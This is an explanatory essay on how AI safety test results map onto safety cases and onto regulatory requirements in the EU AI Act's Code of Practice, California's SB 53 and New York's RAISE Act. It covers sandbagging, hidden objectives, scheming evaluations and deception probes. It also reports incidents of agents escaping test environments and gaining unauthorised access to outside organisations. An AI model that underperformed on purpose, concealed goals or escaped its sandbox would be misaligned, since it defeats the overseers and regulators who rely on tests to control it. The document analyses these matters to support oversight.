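# Matching AI safety test results to the requirements of a regulatory safety case

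## Safety cases, regulatory requirements and the results offered as evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in nuclear power, rail, defence and offshore oil have written safety cases for decades, usually before a major decision such as whether to license a plant. Since 2024, AI companies, governments and researchers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Over the same period, legislators have begun to give AI developers numbered duties. Several of these duties together require much the same justification as a safety case, with each covering part of it. Developers respond with results from AI safety research, including test scores, records of attacks, trials with human participants and studies of models' internal workings.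 Most of that research was done to learn about models rather than to satisfy a regulator.

### What a safety case contains

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence's standard, which requires an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

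A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and a context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The context, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope, specifies which system the case covers, who can use it and how, how long the case holds, and which changes would oblige the developer to write a new one. Some safety engineers use "argument" for the whole tree of claims, while others use it for the single link between one claim and its evidence. The narrower sense is more useful for seeing where a test result enters the case.

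Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case. Its top claim is that a model, open to anyone with a free online account, does not pose unacceptable risk, defined as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer supports this with an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. The argument depends on two smaller claims. The first is that no model below a certain level of ability could cause such an event, and the evidence is the record of a consultation in which named experts set that level. The second is that this model falls below that level, and the evidence is an evaluation report with the methods, results and test script. The context includes an allowance for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and the case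 lapses once actual improvement uses up that allowance.

Neither piece of evidence contains the figure of one in ten million. The evidence consists of experts' judgements about abilities and evaluation scores, so every step from these to an annual probability of mass death has to come from the argument. A reviewer could accept both documents as accurate and still reject the case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness.

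### Origins

Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, trace the practice to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced a licensing scheme that required operators to produce a safety case. Other British industries mostly adopted safety cases after accidents of their own. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led to a formal requirement offshore. Railways became subject to a requirement in 1994, when privatisation was breaking up the network, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996. The results were not always good. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls an aircraft whose safety case had missed obvious risks before a fire killed all 14 people on board.

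Safety cases were extended to frontier AI in 2024, when Buhl and colleagues published their proposal and AISI began researching sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written something similar into their policies for high-capability models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in the older safety-case tradition, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas engineers start the case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. They point out that people trust an aircraft engine because of a long series of design decisions, and only partly because it passed its tests. If an AI safety case leaves out how the developer chose the training data or the training method, nearly all the evidence has to come from tests on the finished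 model.

### A case for one system, a list for all of them

A line item is one separately answerable requirement in a law, a code or a safety case. Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act sets four broad duties for providers of the most advanced models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) summarises them as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), published in July 2025, breaks these duties into numbered commitments and measures. A single measure can contain several line items. For example, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) summarises the measure on model evaluations as requiring that they target specific systemic risks described in scenarios, show high scientific and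 technical rigour, and match the way people are expected to use the model. A reviewer would check each of these requirements differently.

A regulator drafts such a list for every system in scope, before seeing any particular one. The writer of a safety case starts from one system, asks how it could do harm, and bases the claims on the answers. The list can therefore include items that have little bearing on a given model and omit a hazard peculiar to it. Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case must end in an outcome, "the system is safe enough", and that neither conforming to a design standard nor using state-of-the-art tests can replace it. They apply the same reasoning to companies' own safety policies. A developer that has kept to its policy must still explain why doing so avoids unacceptable risk. Someone must likewise argue that a system which meets every item on a regulator's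 list is safe.

Lists of rules still have advantages. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that rules are usually public and clear-cut, and that regulators can enforce them consistently, while the review of a safety case depends on judgement. Sujan and colleagues found that several industries had poorly defined criteria for accepting a case, which puts a heavy burden on a regulator short of staff.

A list of requirements can also include a safety case as one of its items. British nuclear site licences have numbered conditions, and a guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains that condition 23 obliges the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, while conditions 14 and 15 cover the arrangements for producing and periodically reviewing such cases. Similarly, the law firm BCLP notes that a developer following the Code must send the EU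 AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. In this report the developer justifies why the model's risks are acceptable, which makes it close to a whole safety case.

Researchers disagree about how far regulators should go in turning safety cases into rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest doing so continuously, with good practice from today's most advanced systems becoming the rule for later systems of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues reject a similar proposal from other AI researchers, arguing that flexibility was the reason for having safety cases at all. Developers will draw on the same results under either approach.

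### The kinds of result

The simplest test is the benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of marking them. It produces a score, usually the share of correct answers, which means little until someone compares it with a human's or another model's. In a task-based capability test, the model attempts a job, often with tools and over many steps, such as breaking into a practice computer network. The result is the share of jobs completed, or the furthest stage the model reached. Results from both kinds of test depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools or extra training, so a low score may reflect the testers' effort as much as the model's limits.

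In red-teaming, people or other AI systems search for ways to make a model do something it should not. When they succeed, they record the exchange and the method that produced it. One such record is enough to prove that a weakness exists. If a red team finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret, so AISI asks for a separate argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard. A safeguard test uses similar attacks against one particular protection, for example a filter that blocks questions about weapons. Testers report a rate, such as the share of attacks that got through, or the time an attacker needed.

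In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people access to a model and withhold it from another, set both the same task, and measure the difference between the groups. In a safety case, the finding can help justify where to set a capability threshold. Buhl and colleagues list uplift studies among the ways to do this, together with expert consultation and forecasting. Capability evaluations assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

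Studies of model internals examine the computations that produce a model's behaviour. One common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a model's internal activity. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The experiment measured how accurately the probes detect deception, but not how often the model deceives anyone in ordinary use.

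In a security review, specialists examine whether an attacker could steal the model or take control of the system around it, and they list their findings with some grading of severity. Even within one review, the findings rest on different kinds of evidence. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) distinguishes weaknesses that match a known pattern, those found only by reasoning about the code, those that appear only when the system is running, and those that take repeated attacks to establish statistically.

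None of these outputs converts into another. Suppose a model answers 70% of a benchmark's questions, its filter stops 70% of attacks, and 70% of the people it helped finished a task. The three percentages are equal but not comparable, because one is a share of questions, another of attacks and the third of people. A red-team transcript or a reviewer's finding is not a quantity at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which works out how far a clean benchmark result can raise confidence in safety, states that interpretability findings, uplift trials and expert judgement would each need their own statistical model of how the evidence comes about. It leaves combining the results across types as an open problem.

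Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and derived seven families of evidence, which may overlap. For most of them, they name the qualities a reviewer should look for. The right-hand column below shows where the kinds of AI test result fit in their scheme.

| Family of evidence | Qualities to look for, after Lee and colleagues | Where AI test results fit |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Representative data, repeatable procedure, coverage of real conditions of use | Capability tests, red-teaming, safeguard tests, uplift studies |
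| Comparative | Fair comparator, equivalent scope, statistical significance | Benchmarks read against a human or another system |
| Model-based risk analysis | Open assumptions, calibration against data, sensitivity analysis | None directly; test results serve as inputs |
| Expert-derived | Range of expertise, visible reasoning, stated uncertainty | Much of a security review |
| Formal verification | Sound proofs, and a match between the verified model and the real system | Some analysis of code in a security review |
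| Operational | Recent and authentic records, traceable to a version of the system | None before release; later, logs and incident reports |
| Mechanistic | General criteria only, such as independence and reproducibility | Studies of model internals |

The fit is loose in places. Lee and colleagues describe user studies as tests of usability, perceived fairness and human oversight, so an uplift study resembles them more in design than in purpose. The row for model-based risk analysis deserves more attention than it tends to get, because this is the family designed to yield a probability of harm. Buhl and colleagues state their top claim as such a probability, but no test on the list produces one on its own. Lee and colleagues also found that many published safety cases leave out how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is.

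### Three steps from a requirement to a decision

Three steps connect a single requirement to a regulator's decision: matching the requirement to a test, using the test result to support a claim, and combining many claims into one decision. Any of these steps can fail even when the other two are sound.

Someone has to choose a test for each requirement, because legal terms such as "systemic risk" do not specify how to measure them. The closest available test may measure a related but different property. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) notes that public safety rankings measure different things, with one emphasising how well safeguards resist attack and another evaluating companies' safety practices and governance. It also cites an earlier project that mapped existing benchmark questions onto the Code and found substantial gaps in coverage. A developer could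 therefore run all of those benchmarks and still lack evidence for some requirements.

A test result doesn't support a claim that is broader than what the test measured. A case study by Lee and colleagues has this problem. In it, an AI model replaces one of the two human reviewers who score bids for government contracts, and the claim is that the new process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the pairs of human and AI reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, against 3.0% for pairs of humans. These rates measure only consistency, and two reviewers can agree on an unfair score. If the rates are percentages of bids, the difference between them is less than one bid in 200. The check against a 5% tolerance is even weaker, because it uses the 2.8% rate where the paper's own definition calls for the difference between the two rates. Applied to the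 difference, a tolerance of five percentage points would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%.

Better arithmetic would fix that example, but it would not help with every claim. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias. But they argue that such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one.

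The claims must then support a yes-or-no decision. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case to show that a model was incapable of scheming (covertly working against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) faults it for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests without arguing that this one type of evidence was adequate for such a severe risk. Engineers in older industries would have combined testing with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons behind the design and independent assessment. But a broader mix of evidence brings back the problem of units and raises the question of how much each reason for doubt (a "defeater", in the engineers' term) should count against the whole case. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for AISI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows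 how to quantify confidence in the various arguments, or even how to specify the top-level claim.

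## What the rules ask for, line by line

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains ten commitments and 32 numbered measures, with much of the detail in a glossary and four appendices. The commitments follow the order in which a developer would manage a risk. The developer writes a general policy, called a Framework, and identifies the systemic risks that a particular model poses. It then analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, adds protections if it isn't, and reports to the AI Office. Four risks must always be included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer has to look for others as well.

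A checker can verify some measures only by looking at a document or a machine. For others, the checker would have to compare two models, review research methods, or judge how much risk is tolerable. A single measure often involves several of these tasks.

### Items an inspector can verify

The most precise items concern security. Appendix 4.2 asks for a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations" where the developer stores model parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also asks for encryption with "at least 256-bit security" when the developer moves or stores the parameters. Under Appendix 4.3, the developer must check at least every six months which people and programs have access. An inspector could compare the registry with the machines in a data centre and look up the encryption settings without any AI safety research. These checks would not show whether the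 protections would stop a capable thief.

If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to send the AI Office a first report. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so anyone checking whether a report was on time depends on the developer's own records of when it found out.

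Measure 7.3 comes closer to the research. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must give the AI Office "at least five, random samples" of the model's inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results themselves. It is easy to check that a developer has supplied five samples, but if a software fault had spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include no spoiled run 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it will need someone who can recognize a spoiled run.

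Even the security items require judgement. Several include the words "as appropriate", and Measure 6.2 allows a developer to replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because its computers are set up differently. An inspector who finds no registry must then decide whether the substitute provides "accountability over all copies" of the parameters.

Measure 8.1 requires the developer to define clearly who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. Because this could be read in many ways, Samwald and colleagues added a list of posts and committees, such as a board committee that oversees risk and a senior executive who monitors it without also running research or products. A developer that has the whole list in place, as appropriate to its risks, can presume that it meets the measure. The measures on evaluating models and accepting risk have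 no such presumption. The closest equivalent is a statement in Appendix 3.4 that at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

### Comparisons with another model

Appendix 2.2 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model with regard to a particular risk. It sets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could bring about the harm.
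- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or protections that would materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

Only the condition on benchmark scores requires a test result. A developer has good reason to want that result, because a model with this status needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question, and the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model has this status for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months.

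A model can become a reference if it has been through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Either way, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new model can therefore get its status from an older one that nobody assessed under the Code. This makes some sense if a long period of public use without disaster counts as evidence of safety, but Appendix 2 does not require the developer to make that argument.

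Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but under this rule a low score saves them work, and weak elicitation is an easy way to get one. The Code partly protects against this by requiring the developer to run the benchmarks to the standard of Measure 3.2 (the general measure on evaluations) and to allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. How small a difference counts as "negligible" depends on the statistical method used to compare the two scores, which Appendix 2 does not specify. The appendix also permits the developer to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk. Nothing in it prevents a developer from moving to a newer reference model after each full assessment, so minor increases could add up over several releases.

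Commitment 6, on security, contains a much looser comparison. It exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The rationale is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download for free. But the Code specifies no benchmark or margin, and a model can be worse than a downloadable one at most tasks while being better at a dangerous one.

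### The quality of the research

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the glossary's definitions, an evaluation has internal validity if its results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting and free from methodological flaws that could undermine them. It has external validity if its results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

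Samwald and colleagues give eleven examples of how a developer might demonstrate internal validity, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance, repeat runs under different conditions, and steps to keep the test questions out of the training data. A trained reviewer can check these much as a referee checks a journal article. Their examples for reproducibility include peer review, repetition by independent parties, and release of the data and code to the AI Office.

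The rules give only three examples for external validity: the developer can document the test environment, how it differs from the real world, and how diverse it is. The definition requires results to carry over to the real world, but a developer could document all three without showing this. For example, it could list every difference between its practice network and a real company's network without finding out whether a model that fails on one would also fail on the other.

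Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. It requires "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to reduce the risk that testers fail to draw out what the model can do and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the developer's risk scenarios. They must also give the model the kind of tools and software it is likely to have in ordinary use. To check this item, a reviewer would need to know how skilled those potential misusers are and what the best testers elsewhere have recently achieved.

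The second of these keeps changing. The glossary defines "best practice" as what the developers of such models accept as the best methods at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research beyond that. An evaluation that met the standard in January could fall short by June if another laboratory published a better technique. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if a development materially improves the state of the art in evaluation or undermines the external validity of earlier tests, and so gives the developer reasonable grounds to doubt its justification. Research by people who have never dealt with the AI Office can therefore lead to updates by every company that signed the Code.

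Measure 1.2 requires lighter checks at intervals throughout a model's life, which need not meet the standards in Appendix 3. Measure 3.2 requires "open-ended testing" to look for unexpected behaviour. A fixed benchmark cannot meet this requirement because its designers decide in advance what it will measure.

### Judgements about acceptable risk

Under Measure 4.1, the developer must define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. Suppose a developer sets a tier at completing 80% of a set of hacking tasks without help. This is measurable because a capability test can show whether a model reaches it, but the test can't establish that 80% is the right threshold or that a model scoring 79% is safe to release. The developer must separately justify how its tiers ensure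 that the risk is acceptable, which requires evidence about real-world harm.

The developer must also add a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". In the example, the developer might treat the tier as reached at 70%, which leaves ten points for error. The measure lists what the margin should allow for, including improvements in the model after the assessment, weak elicitation, and attackers who get around the protections. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to calculate it. Ten points would be more than enough if better prompting added two points a year, but far too little if it added 20.

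Measure 3.4 of the Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative. One of the Code's examples is a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, quantified its top claim.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The rule is strict, but the developer writes and applies the criteria for what is acceptable.

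The table matches the main items with the results that could answer them.

| Line item | Result or record that could answer it | Who decides whether it does |
|---|---|---|
| "secure internal registry" (Appendix 4.2) | The registry, checked against actual machines | A security reviewer or the AI Office, by inspection |
| "256-bit security" (Appendix 4.2) | Encryption settings and key records | A security reviewer or the AI Office, by inspection |
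| "five, random samples" (Measure 7.3) | Transcripts from each evaluation | The AI Office, by counting, then by reading |
| "similarly safe or safer" (Appendix 2.2) | Benchmark scores for both models, with reasons for the other conditions | The developer, which must justify it in the Model Report |
| "internal validity" (Appendix 3.1) | Sample sizes, repeat runs, checks for leaked test questions | Evaluators first, then the AI Office |
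| "external validity" (Appendix 3.1) | Comparisons of test results with real use, such as incident records or realistic uplift studies | Evaluators first, then the AI Office, with no pass mark |
| "reproducibility" (Appendix 3.1) | An independent repetition of the test | Whoever repeats it, then the AI Office |
| "state-of-the-art" elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | A record of the methods tried, set against the best known elsewhere | Evaluators first, then the AI Office |
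| "measurable" risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Capability tests for whether a model has reached a tier; uplift studies and expert judgement for where to set it | The developer sets the tiers; the AI Office can question them |
| "appropriate" safety margin (Measure 4.1) | Forecasts of improvement, studies of weak elicitation, safeguard tests | The developer sets the margin; the AI Office can question it |
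| "detailed justification" (Measure 7.2) | No single result; an argument that draws on all of them | The developer writes it; the AI Office assesses it |

Results further down the table are closer to AI safety research, and the checker has less to compare them against. An official can be certain that a registry exists, but could read every evaluation in a Model Report, find no fault, and still not know whether the safety margin is large enough.

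### How close Measure 7.2 comes to a safety case

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a "detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer decided to go ahead. The justification corresponds to the top claim of a safety case and the argument for it. The conditions serve the same purpose as the expiry terms in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Measure 7.3 covers the evidence, and Measure 7.6 requires the developer to keep the report up to date.

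The Model Report partly addresses the objection from Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment. The developer has to describe how it trained the model and on what data, and the Code's duties apply throughout the model's life, including its development.

The Code's requirements still fall short of a safety case in several respects. The Code does not require the developer to link specific evidence to specific claims. A report could contain 200 pages of evaluations under Measure 7.3 and a few paragraphs of justification under Measure 7.2, and leave the reader to work out which test supports which sentence. The developer also sets the standard of acceptability, so a careful argument can show that a model meets criteria that were too lenient from the start. Finally, the Code applies to models, whereas a safety case covers a system in a particular setting.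 The Code's recitals ask developers to consider the surrounding software and computing resources only as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

The timing also differs. Engineers in older industries usually write the safety case before the decision it supports. Under Measure 7.7, an AI developer gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. The developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office has received an interim report and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The measure does not require the developer to wait for a reply, so if the Office finds the justification unconvincing, people may already be using the model.

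### What following the Code proves

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed any of it by the end of July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 of the Act and must show by other means that it meets them.

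Samwald and colleagues state in their opening objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A company could in principle follow every measure and still breach Article 55, or ignore the Code and comply. The recitals also call for reading the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This makes it dangerous for a developer to treat the precise items as a checklist, and it gives the AI Office room to reject a test that fits the wording of a measure but reveals little about the risk.

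### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

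Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

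The safety requests correspond to the parts of the Code on security (Commitment 6), external evaluators (Appendix 3.5), and monitoring (Measure 3.5). A developer can answer much of this from its records, for instance by listing the evaluators it hired and the access it gave them. A first request about whether a safety margin was appropriate would be much harder to answer.

Events in July had made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that both companies had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, states that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary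 disclosures insufficient. By late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission had further questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

It is unclear whether the Act covers incidents like these, in which models escape during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, whose recitals recognise a duty to manage risks during development as well as after release. Appendix 4.4 also lists isolated test environments among the protections against a model that tries to copy itself out. But a voluntary code presumably cannot extend the law it is meant to implement.

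If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It is still building up the means to do so. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Office can also call on a Lead Scientific Adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several policy organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, argue that this isn't yet enough. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify information such as evaluation results. They also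 urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

### California and New York

The American state laws require much less, and most of their requirements are easy to inspect. California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

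Such a developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity, and risks from its own internal use of its models. The Code requires thresholds to be measurable, but no provision on the framework does, and none requires the tests behind the thresholds to be valid. When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Following industry best practice in these disclosures is "encouraged, but not required".

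Two provisions give SB 53 more force than this suggests. The developer must comply with its own framework, so a specific promise in it becomes a legal duty. A promise to test for a certain ability every three months binds a company much more tightly than a promise of "regular" testing, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The law also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The quality of a test could matter in California because of this ban, since a developer that presented a weak result as proof of safety might have to show that its statement was reasonable.

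California's SB 53 differs most clearly from the Code in incident reporting. If someone steals a model's parameters and nobody is hurt, the Code treats the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach that the developer must report within five days. Under SB 53, the theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped a test and broke into another company without injuring anyone, SB 53 would require a report only if the harm were catastrophic in scale, or if the agent had deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls and had shown a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

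New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with that of California's SB 53. In the New York State Senate's official version, the amendment's statement of intent matches SB 53's almost word for word. Where California's legislators wrote that they wanted more transparency, "but" that safety would also depend on developers taking due care, New York's wrote "and" instead of "but".

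New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety protocols and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations is $3 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's act also includes a section on rulemaking authority that may let officials add more detailed requirements later.

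## Turning a legal requirement into a test

Laws describe duties in words such as "appropriate" and "rigorous", but tests produce numbers. Before a test result can settle whether a developer has met a duty, someone has to decide how to split the duty into line items, which property each item concerns, which metric measures that property, which data to calculate the metric on, and what score counts as a pass. A different choice at any of these five steps can change whether the same system passes.

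### From a duty to a pass mark

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive areas, such as education and law enforcement, or if it belongs to a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as an MRI scanner. The Code covers separate duties for general-purpose models, although such a model can be part of a high-risk system. The high-risk duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products, under amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

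Splitting this sentence gives at least four separate requirements: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, and consistency over time. The next step is to decide which property each word refers to. In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of predictions that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Act uses the word more broadly. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission explained that accuracy means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. An engineer who used the usual machine learning definition would therefore measure the wrong property, or only part of the required one.

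When lawyers and engineers interpret the same legal requirement, neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is adequate. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), which has a co-author from the AI Office, describes an engineer who is asked to assess robustness and chooses a benchmark with a numerical threshold. A lawyer reading the same legal article thinks about obligations and the state of the art.

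A trial in the same paper shows how much the choice of property matters. The researchers tested a customer chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. They expanded their initial seven demographic categories to eleven after working with the bank's staff, who then wrote more than 100 test prompts in English, French and German. The chatbot showed no overt discrimination. But the researchers also found a problem they had not planned to measure: its safety filter refused some requests linked to particular communities as inappropriate, while accepting equivalent requests linked to others. The chatbot therefore did well if the property is the absence of prejudiced statements, but not if it is equal service.

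### One melanoma detector, several verdicts

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system is accurate enough: the metrics, the balance between them, the way of measuring them, and the threshold. These correspond to the last three of the five decisions, with the choice of metrics split in two. Their running example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate the same four choices.

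Suppose a test set contains 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show melanomas. The system flags 590 moles as suspicious. Of these, 90 are melanomas and 500 are harmless, so it misses 10 melanomas.

A program that classifies 9,490 of 10,000 mole photographs correctly has a statistical accuracy of 94.9%. A program that called every mole harmless would score 99% on the same photographs. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always answered "no" could score about as well as a real app advertised as 99.8% accurate.

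Other metrics separate the two kinds of error. Recall is the share of melanomas that the system finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, here 15%. A hospital worried about missed cancers would look at recall. One short of dermatologists might care more about precision, since 500 healthy people would need an appointment.

The developer can report both numbers or combine them. One common combination is the F-score:

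F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The tester chooses β, and a higher value gives more weight to recall. With β = 1 the system scores 0.26, and with β = 2 it scores 0.45. A reader can't tell from either score how many melanomas the system missed. β is also hard to interpret, because doubling it does not double the weight given to recall.

A more transparent method is to count each missed melanoma as a fixed number of false alarms, U. Suppose an average dermatologist, given the same photographs, would miss 20 melanomas and raise 200 false alarms. The dermatologist's penalty is then 200 + 20U, and the system's is 500 + 10U. These are equal when U is 30, so the system is better only if a missed melanoma is worse than 30 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that some ethicists reject any such comparison because it assumes that a patient's death can be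 weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

The result also depends on the test data. With only 100 melanomas in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 83% to 94%. Overall recall can also hide poor performance on one group. Suppose the system finds 85 of 90 melanomas on light skin but only 5 of 10 on dark skin. In a hospital where half the melanoma patients had dark skin, recall would fall to about 72%. The Act's documentation rules require developers to report accuracy for the relevant groups, but developers first have to decide which groups to look at. A test set can have the right proportions of women and of dark-skinned patients and still contain hardly any dark-skinned women.

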